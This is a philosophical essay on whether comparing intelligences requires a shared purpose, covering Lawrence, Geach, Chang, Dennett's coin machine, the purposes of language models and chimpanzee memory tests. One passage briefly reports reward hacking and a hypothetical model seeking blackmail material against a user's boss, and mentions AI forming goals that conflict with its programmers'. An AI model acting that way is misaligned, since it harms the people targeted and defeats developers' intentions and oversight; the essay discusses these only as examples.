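# Whether calling one mind smarter than another requires a shared purpose

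## What it means to call one system smarter than another

To call one thing smarter than another is to rank the two by intelligence, whether they are schoolchildren, a raven and a pigeon, or a person and a computer program. AI developers make such comparisons constantly, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some writers think it is meaningless to say that a machine has become smarter than people, however tempting a high score makes that conclusion. The futurist Kevin Kelly, quoted in The New Atlantis, holds that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence is not a single dimension. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) argues in *Living Together* that nobody can say how intelligent an action is without knowing what the action is for.

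Thoughts like these combine into an argument with four steps:

1. One system is smarter than another only with respect to some purpose, and the same purpose has to apply to both.
2. Natural intelligence and artificial intelligence have different purposes. People and animals pursue ends of their own, while an AI system does what its makers and users want from it.
3. So neither is smarter than the other overall.
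4. When an AI system beats people on a benchmark, the result shows only that it did better at the tasks on that benchmark.

Kelly supports the third step with a different reason, that intelligence has many dimensions. If so, it may be impossible to say which of two sisters is smarter when they have the same aims but different gifts. The fourth step is also more independent than it looks, because someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can still doubt that a particular benchmark measures it.

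### The ball and the vehicle

Lawrence treats intelligence first of all as a property of an action in a context. If two agents have the same goal and the same information about their surroundings, the one that reaches the goal using fewer resources, such as energy, counts as more intelligent. In his example, someone has kicked a ball over a fence. Taking the direct route to the ball uses less energy than taking a roundabout one, so it is the more intelligent action.

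The verdict can change if the garden belongs to an angry neighbour. It may then be more intelligent to watch the garden first, or to take the longer route under cover, because dealing with the neighbour may use more energy in the end. Suppose the direct route takes 10 units of energy and the route behind the hedge takes 25, and an intruder whom the neighbour notices loses another 100 units running, arguing and keeping out of his way. If the neighbour notices three in ten people on the open lawn and one in twenty behind the hedge, the direct route takes 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40 units on average and the hidden one takes 25 + 0.05 × 100 = 30, so the detour is better. With a milder neighbour, who makes the intruder lose fewer than 60 units, the direct route is still better.

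Lawrence does not need to change the goal from getting the ball to getting it without a row, because he counts the neighbour's anger as energy that the agent will have to use later. Judging which agent is more intelligent therefore requires a goal, but the judgement also depends on the context. The definition's condition about information matters too. An agent who crosses the lawn without having heard of the neighbour is ill-informed, but the definition gives no ground for calling that agent less intelligent.

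The definition ranks two agents that both reach the goal but doesn't cover one that fails. The ranking also depends on what counts as a resource, so someone who counted minutes where Lawrence counts energy might well prefer the lawn. But the definition doesn't require the two agents to be alike, and Lawrence himself goes on to compare people with computers on a single ratio, computing power divided by the rate at which the system can communicate. His rough figures are about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10<sup>16</sup> for a human being, because people compute a great deal and can tell each other very little of it. He concludes from this that the two are fundamentally different in kind, though he still compares them in this one specified respect.

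Lawrence made his other well-known comparison, a broader one, in *AGI*, an episode of John Koetsier's TechFirst podcast. Koetsier asked him about progress towards artificial general intelligence, the hoped-for AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Lawrence thinks the notion is more or less nonsense, and he asked in return whether an "artificial general vehicle" would be a bicycle, a Ford pickup truck or an SR-71 spy plane. Spying on the Soviet Union requires an aircraft that can outrun missiles, but someone who wants to get to work and keep fit may prefer the bicycle. No vehicle is best until somebody specifies the journey. In *The Atomic Human*, the slides of a talk in Cambridge, Lawrence puts this vehicle next to the "faster horse" that Henry Ford's customers would supposedly have asked for.

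The joke reflects an engineering tradeoff, since a vehicle built to carry more is heavier and less aerodynamic. Lawrence sees the same kind of tradeoff in minds. Some people plan and others improvise, and which of them does better depends on how uncertain the task turns out to be, which neither knew when choosing an approach. He grants that general principles exist, as wheels, wings and engines do for vehicles, and says that without them there would be no field of machine learning.

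The existence of trade-offs makes it likely that no mind is best at everything, which is a much weaker claim than that minds of different sorts cannot be ranked. Trade-offs are also empirical, and they can weaken. A new bicycle may be lighter, stronger and cheaper than an old one, which makes it the better bicycle for any ordinary ride. Similarly, a mind that could both plan and improvise, and was good at guessing which a task would call for, would have an advantage over a pure planner across a wide range of tasks. The comparison with vehicles has another limit, because a vehicle has no journey of its own. Vehicles can be compared once the traveller names the journey, so the example supports the need for a named purpose but not the idea that the things compared must have that purpose themselves.

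### Why comparatives need a standard

Step 1 is appealing partly because of how certain adjectives work. In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach (1956) distinguishes two logical kinds of adjective. He calls adjectives like "red" predicative, because "a red book" splits into two facts, that the thing is a book and that it is red. He calls adjectives like "big" and "small" attributive, because "a big flea" does not split in this way. If it did, a big flea would have to be a big animal, and a small elephant a small one. Geach argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

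Geach illustrates the point with a car in the distance. One person can see that the object is red, a colour-blind friend with keener eyes can see that it is a car, and together they know that it is a red car. They could never find out in this way that it is a good car, because what "good" requires depends on the noun, and for an instrument it depends on what the instrument is for. Someone who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity does not yet know what "good hygrometer" means, only how to find out. Geach denies that this makes "good" ambiguous. He compares it to squaring, where each number has exactly one square even though no single multiplier works for all of them.

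Geach does not discuss "smart", but the word behaves like one of his attributive adjectives, since a smart pigeon need not be a smart animal. This favours step 1. But his examples are of two kinds. When we call a tool "good", the standard comes from the tool's function. When we call a flea "big", the standard is only the usual size of fleas, and the comparative does not need even that, since a small elephant is bigger than a big flea whatever purpose either has. If "smart" works like "big", a dull chimpanzee can likewise be smarter than a brilliant pigeon. If it works like "good", asking whether a chimpanzee is smarter than a chess program is like asking whether a hygrometer is better than a knife, and the only sensible reply is "at what?" Grammar alone does not decide between the two. On either reading, Geach's warning applies that words like "thing" and "event" are too empty to carry a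 standard of goodness. He finds it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, though it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism. "System", in "a smarter system", may be nearly as empty.

Ruth Chang (1997) holds in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that every comparison is made with respect to a "covering value", or standard of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* accordingly treats comparison as a three-place relation, in which one compares A with B with respect to V. One career may clearly be better than another for financial stability, even though the two can't be compared on the sense of purpose they bring. Speakers often leave V unsaid because the context supplies it, which may be why "smarter" can seem to need no standard.

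The conclusion that neither system is smarter overall can mean different things, because comparisons can fail in several ways. Chang calls two things incommensurable when no common scale of units measures them both precisely. Such things can sometimes still be ranked. A person may be sure that oatmeal makes a better breakfast than cereal and have no idea by how much. Likewise, a brain might be smarter than a computer, or the reverse, even if no unit of intelligence fits both. Things are noncomparable when the standard does not apply to them, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. They are incomparable when the standard does apply but no positive relation holds between them.

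Chang also argues for a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but their fields were so different that calling them equally creative also sounds wrong. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small difference between neighbours should not make one comparable with him and the other not, so he is comparable with Michelangelo too. Other philosophers reject the argument, and some think that in such cases it is merely vague which of the three ordinary relations holds.

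We can construct a similar series for minds. We could weaken an AI system a little at a time until it can only count to ten. Anyone who accepts that a person is smarter overall than that final program, but calls the comparison with the original system meaningless, has to say which small step made the difference. A defender of the four-step argument can deny that the person is smarter overall than the counting program, but that is hard to accept. And if people and AI systems turn out to be on a par, step 3 is literally true, but Kelly is still wrong to call the question meaningless. Comparing Mozart, a composer, with Michelangelo, a sculptor, required a standard that applied to both, creativity, but not a shared purpose.

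### Three things that "shared purpose" can mean

Suppose a boy, a dog and a drone all go after Lawrence's ball. They share a task goal, which is what counts as success on a particular task. Here it is getting the ball back to the right side of the fence, and in other tasks it might be checkmate or a correct diagnosis. Their own purposes differ. A system's own purpose is what its own organisation tends to bring about, whatever others may use it for. The boy wants to get on with his game, while the dog enjoys the chase. The drone seems to have only a derived purpose, one it owes entirely to a maker or user. Whether such a purpose can ever become a system's own is a separate question. "Shared purpose" can also mean a single standard that somebody has chosen to apply to all three. A passer-by with a stopwatch, for example, can rank them without caring what any of them is after. The person who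 does this is the evaluator, who need not be one of the competitors.

Whether the first two steps of the argument are plausible depends on what "purpose" means. If it means a task goal, step 1 is close to Lawrence's definition and quite plausible, but step 2 is false whenever a person and an AI system attempt the same task. If it means an evaluator's standard, step 1 amounts to Chang's requirement and is hard to deny, but step 2 is unconvincing, because an evaluator can apply one standard to two systems with very different purposes. If it means a system's own purpose, step 2 sounds right, but step 1 then requires two systems to want or serve the same thing before anyone can call one of them smarter, and nothing in Lawrence, Geach or Chang shows that this is necessary. Such a requirement would also rule out calling a monk smarter than a bond trader, or the reverse, because they live for very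 different things, and people do not usually think that difference settles the question. So the argument may rely on one meaning of "purpose" to make step 1 plausible and another to make step 2 plausible.

A defender can answer that an overall comparison still depends on each system's own purposes. Comparing two systems at one task is easy enough, but a general verdict across many tasks requires someone to decide which tasks count and how much. On this view, only the life a creature actually leads could settle that. Finding moths by echo, for example, matters a great deal to a bat and not at all to an accountant.

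This is a better argument than the original, and its point about weights has independent support. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) count a system as generally intelligent to the degree that it can use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. Turning this into a single number requires sorting tasks into types, weighting each type, scoring the system on all of them and combining the scores. They argue that one such model might give a system 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They conclude that intelligences do not fall on one line.

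They still allow some comparisons. Chess machines, they say, are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric, and that kind of verdict is safe because nearly all the metrics agree. For a given list of tasks, weights also stop mattering when one system does at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one, a relation called dominance. The point about weights shows that an overall verdict often reflects an evaluator's choices, but not that the creature's own purposes must determine those choices. Whether the slide in the argument seriously weakens it depends on cases, and the useful cases are those in which the three readings of "shared purpose" give different answers.

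### Realists and pluralists about intelligence

The dispute over "smarter" rests on an older one over what intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two camps among AI researchers. They regard the camps as the ends of a spectrum and think the assumptions of both mostly go unstated. Intelligence realism holds that a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism denies all three claims and holds that there are many such processes with no common standard among them, that each makes sense only within its ecological and evolutionary setting, and that comparing intelligence across systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

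How people phrase a comparison often shows which camp they belong to. A realist will simply say that X is more intelligent than Y. Someone in the middle will add "at task T", and a thorough pluralist will reject comparisons between different kinds of system as a category error. A researcher can also mix these views, believing in one universal process but testing each ability separately because nobody has a workable universal measure yet. Realists don't have to rank every system on a single scale, since different systems might be the best possible under different resource limits.

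Step 3 of the argument is close to the pluralists' last claim, but pluralists reach it from a theory of what intelligence is, and a person can accept step 1 without one. Lawrence, for example, insists that the goal has to come first but also believes in general principles, which places him somewhere in the middle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel belong there too, because they think intelligence has many dimensions but are still willing to make some comparisons.

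Oldenburg and colleagues describe two awkward consequences of strict pluralism. First, if the only fair standard for a system is its exact pairing with its environment, then by that standard the system can be compared only with itself. Second, if intelligence means whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature cope with its surroundings, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the concept becomes "analytically vacuous" because it applies to everything and so explains nothing. They suggest that a pluralist would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. This seems right as far as it goes, but "more dangerous" and "more efficient" are also comparatives, and a pluralist who uses them across different kinds of system has accepted that a named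 standard is enough to compare systems that don't share a way of life.

### Four kinds of position

Even if someone established that one system was smarter than another, it would still be unclear whether being smarter gave the first system the second's position, meaning the place that a being holds. There are four kinds of position, and performance matters differently in each.

A job is the simplest case. If a bakery needs bread by six in the morning and another person or a machine can bake it better or more cheaply, the owner has a reason to switch. That reason may not be decisive, because the current baker probably also does things that aren't in the contract. Performance counts toward a title only within the rules of the competition, so a motorboat that crosses a lake faster than any swimmer does not become the swimming champion.

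An office or a relationship depends on how someone came to hold it. A mayor is mayor because the town elected her, and a godfather is a godfather because the parents asked him. A stranger who would run the town better has at most a claim to be considered next time, and a stranger who would give the child wiser advice has hardly any claim at all.

The last kind is the standpoint of a living thing with interests. A hen in a cold shed has an interest in getting warm. A thermostat and heater can serve that interest well, and may keep the shed's temperature steadier than the hen's body can keep its own, but they do not have the interest themselves.

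## Dennett's vending machine and the source of a system's purpose

Step 2 of the argument holds that natural and artificial intelligence have different purposes, which the examples of the hen and the thermostat make seem plausible. Whether the claim is true depends on what gives a thing its purpose, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought many of his colleagues were wrong about that.

### A coin machine in Panama

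In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. He calls the device a "two-bitser", after "two bits", slang for a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a physical state he labels Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight sometimes does the same, which the machine's owners would call a mistake.

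Someone ships the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas. For years American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine can't tell the two apart, though a person easily can from the design. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the quarter-balboa, which was a kind of slug in the United States, is now the right coin, and the US quarter is the slug.

Suppose the machine accepts 1,000 coins in its first month in Panama, 990 of them balboas and 10 of them US quarters. It has made 10 mistakes by the Panamanian owner's standard and 990 by the American maker's. It has made none if the standard is only whether each coin has the weight, thickness, diameter and material that its mechanism responds to.

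The journey alone doesn't change the machine's function. Dennett thinks that if the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect balboas, then detecting them is its function from the first coin. If the machine arrived by accident, detecting balboas is not yet its function when it accepts the first one, although somebody may soon notice that it is useful and put it to work. In either case, any purpose it has there is derived from the people who choose or use it.

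Most philosophers accept that what a vending machine's states mean depends on what people use the machine for. Many of them, including John Searle and Jerry Fodor, think people are different. When a man looks out the window and thinks he sees a horse, what he is thinking doesn't seem to depend on anybody's use for him. These philosophers say that human minds have original intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Dennett's dispute with them is mainly over meaning, but it also bears on purpose, because he thinks a state can be mistaken only if there is something it is supposed to do.

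### Things that make themselves

The idea that living things have purposes in a way that tools do not is old. In the second part of his *Critique of Judgment* (1790, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*), Immanuel Kant asked what could justify calling a product of nature an end. He answered that a thing is a natural end "if it is cause and effect of itself" (quoted in *Kant on Teleological Thinking and Its Failures*, 2013). A tree grows the leaves that feed it, whereas a watch doesn't make its own springs.

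Biologists and philosophers now call this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell does it. Its metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and lipids, which fold and assemble into working parts, including the cell's membrane, but only in the right internal conditions. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what crosses the membrane, and it does all this without anyone telling it to. Jaeger concludes that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, and that this goal requires no thought or intention. A bacterium that swims towards food is already acting on its own behalf. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can set their own goals because they are organised in this way, and that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism works out what is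 relevant to it.

Jaeger allows that software can have purposes and even choose among several tasks without anyone stepping in. But he holds that its goals come from outside, because it always pursues them on behalf of some person or organisation. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes the same point about intelligence. A tool, he writes, shows only the "derived intelligence" of the person who designs or uses it. He adds that a dog will learn to sit for a biscuit because it already likes food, but a program's reward makes no difference to the program unless something already matters to it.

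Animals do differ from vending machines in that an animal without water looks for some, while a vending machine without electricity just stops. This is also why we can say what is bad for a hen without asking why the farmer keeps her. But this is a difference in how things work now, and people easily confuse it with a difference in where their purposes came from, which is the subject of Dennett's reply to his opponents.

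### A robot for the year 2401

Dennett imagines someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Nobody can promise to look after the capsule for four hundred years, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. Other people may have the same idea, in which case the robot will have to compete or bargain with theirs. The sleeper can't foresee all this and has to let the robot work out its own plans, with the sleeper's survival as its one ultimate goal. Some of these plans may take a century, and some may even be against the sleeper's interests, for instance if another robot persuades this one to give up its mission.

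If artefacts can have only derived purposes, then this robot's purposes are derived too, however well it plans. Dennett points out that people are then in much the same position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that living things are survival machines, which natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to serve something else, ours seem to be derived for the same reason.

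Dennett doesn't think it matters that the robot's maker had a plan while natural selection has no foresight. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he cites a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, to make a beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks the theory is right about this. Hearts are for pumping blood because selection favoured hearts that did so, although nobody decided that they should.

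Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that design and selection don't fix functions in the same way. A designer's intention is enough to give a corkscrew the function of opening bottles, even if nobody ever uses it. But past selection can give a baby's heart its function only if the baby's heart is the same type of thing as the hearts that selection favoured, and Nanay finds no satisfactory account of what makes it so:

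- Shape won't do, because a fish's heart has only one auricle and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Shared descent won't do either. An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share a line of descent, but one is a wing and the other is a leg.
- Sorting organs by function would give the right groups, but function is the very thing that the account was meant to explain.

Nanay also mentions a debate among philosophers of biology over whether selection can explain an individual's traits. Elliott Sober argues that selection only removes the less fit, and that mutation and inheritance explain the survivors' traits. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain those traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

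If Nanay is right, Dennett can't say that our purposes are derived in the same way as a robot's. But this doesn't show that a machine can't have purposes of its own, and Nanay says that he hasn't shown that computers can't think. If past selection doesn't settle what a mind is for, its present organisation presumably helps to settle it. That fits with Jaeger and Bruiger, who both emphasise how an organism keeps itself going, but it also means that an artefact could have purposes of its own. Bruiger accepts that a machine which produced and maintained itself would have its own goals, and he warns that these might conflict with its programmers'. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, expects developing AI systems to form their own objectives, though he thought that the systems of the time mostly followed their creators' objectives. So even if every present AI system has only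 derived purposes, that is not because it is artificial.

### Contraception and the purposes of people

A creature's aims can also differ from what the process that produced it favoured. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that evolution kept the brain's programs to the extent that they regulated behaviour in ways that produced descendants. A couple who use contraception are trying to have sex without having children. They are succeeding at what they want to do, although they would be deliberately failing if their purpose were the one that selection favoured.

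This can happen because selection works through substitutes inside the animal rather than acting directly on each choice it makes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls these substitutes "vicarious selectors", a term taken from Donald T. Campbell. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. The substitutes are imperfect, since some sweet fruits are also poisonous. Sexual desire can be understood as another substitute, which usually led to offspring until contraception separated the two.

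Natural intelligence doesn't have a single purpose to contrast with that of AI. A woman on the pill who is studying for a law exam has a body that maintains itself, desires that helped her ancestors to have children, and a plan to become a lawyer. Bruiger himself says that a conscious person's tasks need not be those of the biological organism. Most disputes about whether AI is smarter concern the person's tasks, such as law, medicine and chess. Checkmate does little to keep a player alive, just as it does little to keep a computer running. If it is still the player's own goal, that is because she has adopted it and acts on it, even though she probably got it from a parent or a chess club. A goal can therefore come from outside and become one's own. Whether an AI system can adopt a goal in this way depends on how training changes the system.

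### What a language model is for

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. Heylighen describes how the model first learns to predict words in billions of texts written by people. The training procedure strengthens the connections that led to a good prediction and weakens the others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts the model towards responses that people approve of. This leaves at least four candidates for the model's purpose: what the training rewarded, what the developer wants, what the user asks for, and any goals the model acquired during training.

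The purposes set by a chatbot's training, its user and its developer can easily conflict. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to get back her £900 deposit. Her case is weak, because she left the oven filthy. The chatbot writes an indignant letter demanding the full amount, and she is delighted with it. The landlord would have returned £600 if asked politely, but the letter offends him and he refuses to pay anything. The letter does well by the standards of training, because it is a plausible continuation of the conversation and the user approved of it. But it fails by the tenant's aim, which was to get the money. The developer has pleased a customer who may be angry next month. As with Dennett's vending machine, we can't say whether the chatbot made a mistake until we know whose purpose to judge it by.

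The training objective was a rule for changing the model, though it can look like the model's own purpose because it shaped the model so thoroughly. In the systems Heylighen describes, the connections stay fixed after training, and nobody checks the chatbot's next word against a true continuation. Inferring from this objective that the chatbot wants to predict text would be like inferring that the couple want children.

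Heylighen thinks that language models have no autonomous goals. He calls them "allotelic", meaning that any goals they form are subordinate to goals that people give them. A model doesn't produce its own components, and it would do nothing to restore its power supply after a failure. He accepts that training leaves a model with "acquired preferences", but denies that these are "inherent values", because they don't rest on any process of staying alive. He adds that a model is inactive between inputs. If its output describes anxiety caused by a user's message and the user deletes the chat, nothing of that anxiety remains.

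The point about inactivity is weak, since a sailor under anaesthetic still wants to get home. The point about staying alive is stronger, but it shows only that a model lacks an organism's purposes, and many human aims don't serve survival either. Heylighen also defines values as systematic preferences, which lead someone to choose consistently among options. By that definition, a model that consistently prefers some responses to others already has values, though it lacks the bodily need that he thinks gives our values their force.

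Whether a particular model has acquired goals that it pursues from one task to the next is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by pointing out that the model has no metabolism. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a system in training finds a way to earn the reward without doing what its designers intended. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He regards this as a badly chosen means to the user's goal, and thinks developers can prevent it by training the model to respect ethical limits. He may be right, and neither example proves that a model has a purpose of its own, but both make it unsafe to assume, as step 2 does, that an AI system does only what its makers and users want.

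### The stone and the knife

Even if Heylighen is right that a language model has no purpose of its own, we might still be able to compare it with a person.

A stone on a beach isn't for anything, while a kitchen knife is for cutting. Someone who needs to cut a rope can try both, and will usually find that the knife cuts better, though a freshly broken flint may cut better than a knife that has spent ten years loose in a drawer. The comparison requires a rope and someone who wants to cut it, just as comparing Lawrence's vehicles required a traveller, but it doesn't require the stone to have a purpose. The purpose of knives affects whether something is a good knife, as Geach's remarks about hygrometers suggest, but not whether it cuts a rope better than a stone does.

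What counted as an error for Dennett's coin machine changed in Panama because people there used it for a different purpose, but its ability to tell one disc from another stayed the same. If a cashier with her eyes shut competed with it at separating coins from washers, whoever won in the United States would presumably also win in Panama.

Bruiger makes a similar point when he writes that intelligence is always measured by someone, with a particular yardstick and for particular purposes. He is warning against treating intelligence as a substance that things contain. But the purposes he mentions are those of the evaluator rather than of the system being measured.

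### Is intelligence like sharpness?

A defender of the argument can answer that an edge is sharp whatever it is for, but intelligence is skill in pursuing one's own ends, so a thing without ends of its own has no intelligence to compare. This answer has some merit. Nobody thinks a boulder is clever because it rolls down a hill to where a spectator hoped it would. Intelligence also seems to include judgement about which problems are worth solving, which Bruiger distinguishes from the ability to solve them. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence includes the ability to set and adjust one's own goals, along with reasoning, learning and common sense.

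The boulder does show that reaching the right result isn't enough, but it falls short because it can't adjust its path. A wall across the slope stops it. A route-planning program that is given a report of a flooded road will search for another route, even though a driver typed in the destination and the program has no wish to arrive. So the difference between the program and the boulder doesn't depend on whose purpose the program serves.

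The same is true of people who work for ends they don't share. Imagine that an army captures two mathematicians and forces each to break a cipher. The first secretly supports the army and wants it to read the messages. The second hates it and works only to avoid a beating. If the second finds her key in two days and the first needs two weeks for an equally hard cipher, the second is the better codebreaker, at least on this evidence. The defender can point out that the second still had an end of her own, avoiding the beating, and that a language model may have nothing like that. This is true, but her fear explains why she worked on the cipher, not how well she did it. To judge her skill, we need to know about the cipher, how long she took and what help she had.

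The defender's answer also leads to some strange rankings. The philosopher Alva Noë accepts one in NHPR's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence*. He admits that single-celled organisms are not very bright, but says "they are smarter than clocks and supercomputers", because an amoeba seeks food and makes itself. In his view, IBM's Watson, the computer that beat human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered no questions, and people used it to play the game much as they use a clock to tell the time. Noë may well be right that the amoeba has a kind of autonomy that Watson lacked, but "smarter" is a misleading name for it. People who ask whether a machine has become smarter than their doctor want to know about diagnosis and judgement, and hearing that an amoeba is also smarter than the machine would tell them nothing about either.

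Noë's view is also awkward for the four-step argument because it implies a ranking. If intelligence is skill in pursuing one's own ends, and a machine has no ends of its own, the natural conclusion is that every living thing is smarter than the machine. This contradicts step 3, according to which neither is smarter. The defender could reply that the standard doesn't apply to machines, just as tastiness doesn't apply to the number four. That saves step 3, but step 2 must then be changed to the claim that the AI system has no purpose of the relevant kind, rather than a different purpose from a person's. The reply also implies that a system would become comparable with people as soon as it acquired a goal of its own, even though it had not become better at anything.

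Survival doesn't help much as a standard. Bruiger, who defines biological intelligence as the ability to survive, accepts that all living things then count as intelligent, which Oldenburg and colleagues thought would empty the concept of meaning. Survival would also be a poor guide to most human comparisons, since a brilliant mountaineer may die younger than a dull one.

Bruiger and Jaeger both leave room for ordinary comparisons. Jaeger granted in 2023 that algorithms might outdo people at specific tasks, but denied that they would ever surpass us in general intelligence. That denial depends partly on his definition, which excludes any system that can't set its own goals, however well it does everything else. Bruiger says that AI "more intelligent than humans" can simply mean that a machine exercises a skill people value and achieves human goals more effectively. He doubts that general intelligence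 is a skill of this sort. Perhaps only an agent with its own ends can decide well what to aim at. If so, people are ahead of machines without their own ends in one important ability, but that is no reason not to compare them on other abilities.

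## Ants, nutcrackers and chimpanzees: comparing animals that live differently

Comparative psychologists study how different species learn, remember and solve problems. They had to work out how to compare animals with very different lives long before anyone wanted to compare people with AI systems, and they made some instructive mistakes.

### One problem or two?

A desert ant looking for food wanders over ground with almost no landmarks and then walks more or less straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, keeping a running record of the distance and direction it has travelled. If an ant walks 40 metres north and then 30 metres east, the nest is √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west, and the ant heads in about that direction. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird of the crow family, stores seeds in thousands of places and finds them again by remembering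 where they are.

Oldenburg and colleagues use both animals to illustrate the dispute between realists, who think intelligence is the same thing in every system, and pluralists, who don't. The ant's method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the straight route and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists take this to show that the best way to navigate depends on the place. Realists reply that ants and people have different solutions to the same abstract problem of finding a good path when the way is uncertain. A realist could likewise say that a nutcracker looking for its seeds and a woman looking for her keys have the same memory problem.

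Pluralists think "path planning" is a description that people impose on the ant's behaviour afterwards, with human goals in mind. In their view, the ant and the person are different agents in different surroundings, so they have no common problem and it makes no sense to ask which solves it better.

Many ants follow scent trails, but a desert ant can find its way home by path integration, which doesn't rely on a chemical gradient. This counts against one part of the pluralist case as Oldenburg and colleagues present it, that ants merely follow chemical gradients that happened to help their ancestors. If a researcher picks up a desert ant that is about to go home and puts it down some distance away, the ant walks the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the first spot, then searches for a nest that isn't there. It is hard to describe this without saying that the ant has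 missed its nest. An ant that stays lost in the desert will die whether or not anyone is watching, so getting home is not just a purpose that an analyst assigns to it.

Pluralists are right, though, that the abilities grouped under a word like "navigation" can differ greatly. The ant needs one estimate, which it can discard when it gets home, while the nutcracker needs many memories that last for months. Scoring them by the number of places remembered would favour the nutcracker, while scoring them by the error in heading after a winding walk on bare ground would probably favour the ant. Each result would be informative, but neither would show which animal is the better navigator in general.

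### Ayumu and the nine students

The best-known contest between people and another species concerned working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using it. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, tested three chimpanzee mothers and their three young. One mother, Ai, had already learned to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals, but the other five chimpanzees had never worked with numerals. In 2004, when the young were four, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. About a year later they made the task harder by covering the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as a chimpanzee touched the first one, so it had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. The young generally did better than their mothers, and Ai's son Ayumu did best of all.

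Inoue and Matsuzawa designed a stricter test to compare chimpanzees with people. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares covered all of them. The shortest display lasts about as long as a person needs to make one eye movement, which leaves no time to look around the screen. Someone who touched the squares at random would get the order right once in 120 attempts.

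Ayumu, Ai and nine university students took this test. Inoue and Matsuzawa graphed the scores but didn't give the numbers. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) put Ayumu's accuracy at about 79% when the display lasted 210 milliseconds, the shortest time tested. He did almost as well then as with the longest display, 650 milliseconds. The students and Ai got worse as the display got shorter, and Roberts and Quillinan report in *The Chimp Challenge* that they scored between 20% and 40% at 210 milliseconds. Ai did worse than the average student. The difference between Ayumu and the students was statistically significant at 430 and 210 milliseconds but not at 650.

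Roberts and Quillinan also report that a complete correct sequence earned a reward, while a single mistake ended the trial without one. In a video that the blogger Jason Collins describes in *Chimps 1, Humans 0*, Ayumu collects a piece of apple for each correct answer. Inoue and Matsuzawa don't say what the students received, so it's hard to judge how much the students cared about doing well.

Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, and they described the conditions as "exactly identical". The screen and the displays were identical, but the preparation differed. Ayumu, one of the chimpanzees, had trained before the test began, with a lot of practice on the version without a time limit, while the students had no practice at all. Each chimpanzee also did ten sessions of 50 trials and each student did one, but this probably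 matters less than the training, because Ayumu did about equally well from his first session.

Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice on the task, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, found that two university students substantially outperformed him after adequate practice. In a letter to *Science*, which Collins quotes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Cook and Wilson called the difference in practice a "basic methodological error" and complained that the media kept repeating the claim anyway.

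The practice results remove the support for the original claim, at least for five numerals. Inoue and Matsuzawa had compared a trained chimpanzee with untrained people, and the chimpanzee's lead disappeared once people had some training. Four people are too few to show how well humans in general would do, but their results are enough to refute the idea that Ayumu could do something with five numerals that human adults can't. The results don't show that people have better memories than chimpanzees, because Ayumu was only one chimpanzee, and an unusually good one, since his mother did worse than the students.

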